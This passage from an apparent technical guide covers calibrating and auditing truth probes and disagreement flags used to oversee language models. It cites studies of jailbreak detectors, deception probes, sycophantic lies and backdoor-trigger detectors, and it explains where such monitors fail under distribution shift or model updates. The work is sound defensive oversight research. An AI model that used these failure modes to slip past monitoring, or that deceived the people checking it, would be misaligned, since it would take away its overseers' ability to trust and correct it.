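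Hard questions can also make the threshold too high. If the candidates' probabilities all move towards 0.5, or the candidates all rate the same misconception as true, the gaps between them shrink and the flag misses more errors. Labels on easy questions alone don't show whether the threshold is too high or too low for hard ones.

### Thresholds that miss their target

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce material it would normally refuse. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5 percent of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Then they counted false alarms on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts by real users. One detector was a linear probe on the model's activations, the same kind of classifier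 as a truth probe.

| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat | False alarms on WildChat | Jailbreaks detected, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Chance can't explain these rates, because sampling error with 200 prompts would seldom take the false-alarm rate above about 9 percent. The threshold came out too low because the Dolly prompts had lower scores than the real ones. For the linear probe, one reason for the lower scores may be that its harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts. An overseer who sets the threshold on statements much like the candidates' training statements would repeat that mistake. But training can't be the whole reason, because a detector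 that measures only how unpredictable the text is, and needs no examples of harmless prompts, still had false-alarm rates of 12 to 17 percent on ToxicChat.

Setting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false alarms, but the last column shows that the probe then detected fewer jailbreaks. Much of its apparent success at detecting them had come from a threshold that flagged too many prompts.

Monitors that read the activations of language-model agents have the same weakness. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a threshold meant to allow 10 percent false alarms. On the calibration data, the upper confidence limit for the false-alarm rate was 8.9 percent, but on the test data 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7 percent, crossed the threshold. A result that bad would have had a probability of about 0.2 percent if both sets had come from the same source. For classifiers of malicious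 prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that the best cutoff ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

A threshold can also fail when developers compute it on different units from the ones it judges. *Did you lie?* (2026) tried to reproduce a published probe for detecting deception. The released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe was supposed to judge each response by its average score. Correcting this lowered the share of lies detected on one dataset from 96 to 73.2 percent. For a disagreement flag, the overseer should compute the gap the same way on labelled and new statements.

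### Truth probes on new tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports the closest test with truth probes. It used seven collections of questions on subjects including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. For each collection, the researchers trained probes on the other six to judge whether a model's answer was correct. They wanted the probes to accept at most 30 percent of the wrong answers in the left-out collection.

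| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile across tasks | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default cutoff | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal quantile | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal method for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

These thresholds limit a single probe's mistakes rather than a disagreement flag's false alarms, but they depend on the same assumption about the source. The conformal quantile met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The method designed for several tasks limited wrong answers much better, but only by rejecting three quarters of the right ones.

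A probe can fail on statements that are harder than the ones it was trained on, even when the topic is the same. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore carried information about the harder statements, but the probe trained on easier ones could barely use it. The result was similar for arithmetic when the number of operations rose from two to three. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the drop, and the models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters.

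If five independent candidates are each right on 57 percent of hard statements, at least one disagrees with the others on 93 percent of them. The flag is then useless, and a new threshold can't make up for candidates this weak.

There is better news from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They also found that the angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's task. A better measure takes account of how the activations vary:

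similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test statements. This similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those statements, so an overseer can calculate it from the scores alone.

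But the probes from all five kinds of truth failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC was about 0.55. A probe trained on every type of data, including these lies, did well, so the failure came from gaps in the training data.

### Claims without a factual answer

Some new questions may have no right answer at all. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school maths problems with political value claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give right solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

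relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on the maths solutions and X is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. The value is near 1 when the political scores cluster around the maths average, and 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and tested prompting, single probes and weighted sums of probes. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method without labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60 percent. If the two sets have the same average, 60 percent means the political scores are 82 percent as spread out as the maths scores. The measure also falls when the averages differ, even if the political scores are close together. This affected CCS, which separated the examples partly by which dataset they came from. So a low value doesn't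 always mean overconfidence, although they show one prompting method that was clearly overconfident.

The effect on a flag based on the probability gap depends on what the candidates track. Suppose five candidates each give a value claim either 0.95 or 0.05, independently and with equal chance. They all agree only 6 percent of the time, so 94 percent of such claims have a gap of 0.90. If 200 of 2,000 statements are value claims, they add about 188 flags that no reviewer can settle by looking up the facts. But if all five candidates track political leaning, they agree confidently and the claims go unflagged. Canavan and colleagues did not measure how often their methods disagreed on these claims, so either outcome is possible.

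Reviewers therefore need a third verdict, "no factual answer", and the overseer should count flags that get this verdict separately from false alarms. If there are many, a separate classifier could remove value claims before the flag runs. Canavan and colleagues got good results from a probe trained on labelled maths solutions and on political claims, which were given a target of 0.5. But maths and politics are easy to tell apart by topic, so a classifier trained on such a mixture might not recognise value claims in other subjects.

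The experiment also weakens Burns's hope of recognising the truth-tracking candidate by its confidence on questions too hard for people, because a candidate can apparently be confident when there is no fact to track.

### Watching for drift without labels

The easiest check is to track the share of statements flagged. In the worked example, 130 of 2,000 statements, or 6.5 percent, had gaps above the threshold. If a new batch of 500 statements comes from the same source, about 20 to 45 of them should be flagged, with 95 percent confidence. A batch with 80 flags almost certainly differs from the original pool.

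The count may differ because the reference is making more errors or because the rivals are raising more false alarms, and the count alone doesn't show which. A steady count doesn't prove that the flag still works, because extra false alarms can offset a fall in caught errors. Breaking the count down by subject, length and origin helps to find the statements responsible.

The overseer can also calculate the correlation between each rival's scores and the reference's on the new statements. A sharp fall shows that two candidates that used to measure the same thing no longer do, but it doesn't show which one has stopped tracking truth.

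The overseer can also test this by reversing a rival's verdicts and comparing how often the rival contradicts the reference before and after. For a strong rival in the worked example, those rates are 9.5 and 90.5 percent. If both rates are near 50 percent on new statements, the rival's verdicts have little to do with the reference's. If the reversal reduces the contradictions, either the rival or the reference has probably swapped true and false on this kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues found such swaps in probes from early layers, which ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards. The test works best on one rival at a time.

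### Planting statements with known answers

The overseer can test whether the flag still catches errors, which drift checks can't show, by mixing in hard statements whose truth or falsity is reliably known, such as computer-verified calculations or misconceptions that research has refuted. If the reference gets 40 of these wrong and the flag catches 34 of those errors, the estimated catch rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 70 to 94 percent. If the reference is right on 70 percent of the planted statements, the overseer needs about 133 of them to obtain 40 errors.

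As a baseline, the overseer replaces the rivals with the same number of random directions, orients and calibrates them on the same labels, and picks a threshold that gives the same number of flags. If the random probes catch 33 of the 40 errors, the real rivals are adding almost nothing. A classifier that sees only the wording is also worth trying. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a wording-only classifier trained on "larger than" statements was right on 0 percent of "smaller than" statements. The probe trained on the same statements was right on only 7 percent, so its answers were little better than what the wording alone would give.

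The planted statements should cover several kinds of error, and the overseer should report the catch rate for each. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector on Llama-2 that ranked one family of jailbreaks well above harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.942, but detected only 11.4 percent of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6 percent, it detected all of them, because these similar prompts had scores bunched just below the stricter threshold. Planted misconceptions from a single source could bunch in the same way and make the flag look much better or worse than it is.

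Planted statements must also have the same format as the real ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best probe directions became almost perpendicular to the original ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) note that chat formatting shifts a truth probe's scores, so they report differences between scores.

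Planted statements have known answers, so even well-chosen ones may differ from questions that nobody can check. If the flag does well on them, that is encouraging, but it can't establish a catch rate for those questions.

### Auditing the unflagged statements

Reviewing flagged statements shows the overseer how many are false alarms, but not how many errors the flag missed, because those are in the unflagged statements. Suppose two flags each select 100 statements, and the reference is wrong on 50 of them in both cases. The reviews would look identical, even though one flag could have missed no errors and the other 200.

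The remedy is to label a random sample of unflagged statements from the new batch. If the reference is right on all 60 statements in the sample, the calculation used earlier for unflagged labels puts the error rate among unflagged statements below 4.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One error raises the limit to 7.7 percent. These limits don't depend on the old labels or the candidates, because the sample comes from the new statements. They are still loose, since even 4.9 percent of 1,870 unflagged statements would be about 91 errors.

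Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged statements together, without knowing which are which. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the person checking automatic labels on 90 records of agent behaviour could see those labels and, for 67 records, confirmed them all in one step. The paper warns that this favours agreement. High agreement can also mean little when most cases have the same answer. For one label in the paper, 75 of 81 human verdicts were negative, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

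*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a better design. A person reviewed ten cases for each of three automatic judges without seeing the judge's verdicts: four the judge had marked positive, three it had marked negative and three borderline ones. The person disagreed with the judges three times, and each time the researchers concluded that the person had misread the instructions. A second reviewer should therefore check any error an audit finds in an unflagged statement before the overseer counts it as a miss.

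An audit can also find errors that all the candidates share, which no threshold can catch. Shared errors are common among language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Probes that all read one model's activations may share even more errors.

### When to reset the threshold

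If flags become more frequent, the overseer should collect new labels rather than raise the threshold straight away, since the extra flags may mark real errors. The overseer should label a random sample of the new statements and apply the order-statistic rule again. If the new statements come from several sources, each source needs its own labelled sample to have its own guarantee.

A new threshold is enough only if the candidates still separate true from false. It would be enough for the detector in *SpecGuard* (2026), which finds hidden triggers planted in language models. The detector's normal scores varied across kinds of task, but even on the hardest kind it separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.874. The paper recommends setting the threshold on typical prompts instead of building a new detector for each task. A new threshold would not be enough for the city-counting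 probes, which would need retraining on harder statements.

The overseer should also check the threshold whenever the language model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a check that needs no new labels. The check runs the harmless calibration examples through the updated model, computes the new mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores, and uses a normal curve to estimate what share of scores exceeds the old threshold. For example, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the estimate becomes 6.7 percent.

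Gaps between probabilities don't follow a normal curve, so counting is simpler for a disagreement flag. The overseer runs the 80 labelled statements through the updated model and counts how many of the reference's right answers now have gaps above the threshold. None did before the update, because the threshold was set at the largest gap among them. If several do now, the threshold needs resetting. Even if none do, the overseer has to test whether the flag catches errors, because both versions of the check measure only false alarms.

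Some updates change both the scores and the direction that represents truth. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, and in one of them a newly trained truth probe had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original model's probe. Fine-tuning models to play historical characters changed the direction much less. After any substantial retraining, it is safer to repeat the search for candidates and set a new threshold than to adjust the old threshold.
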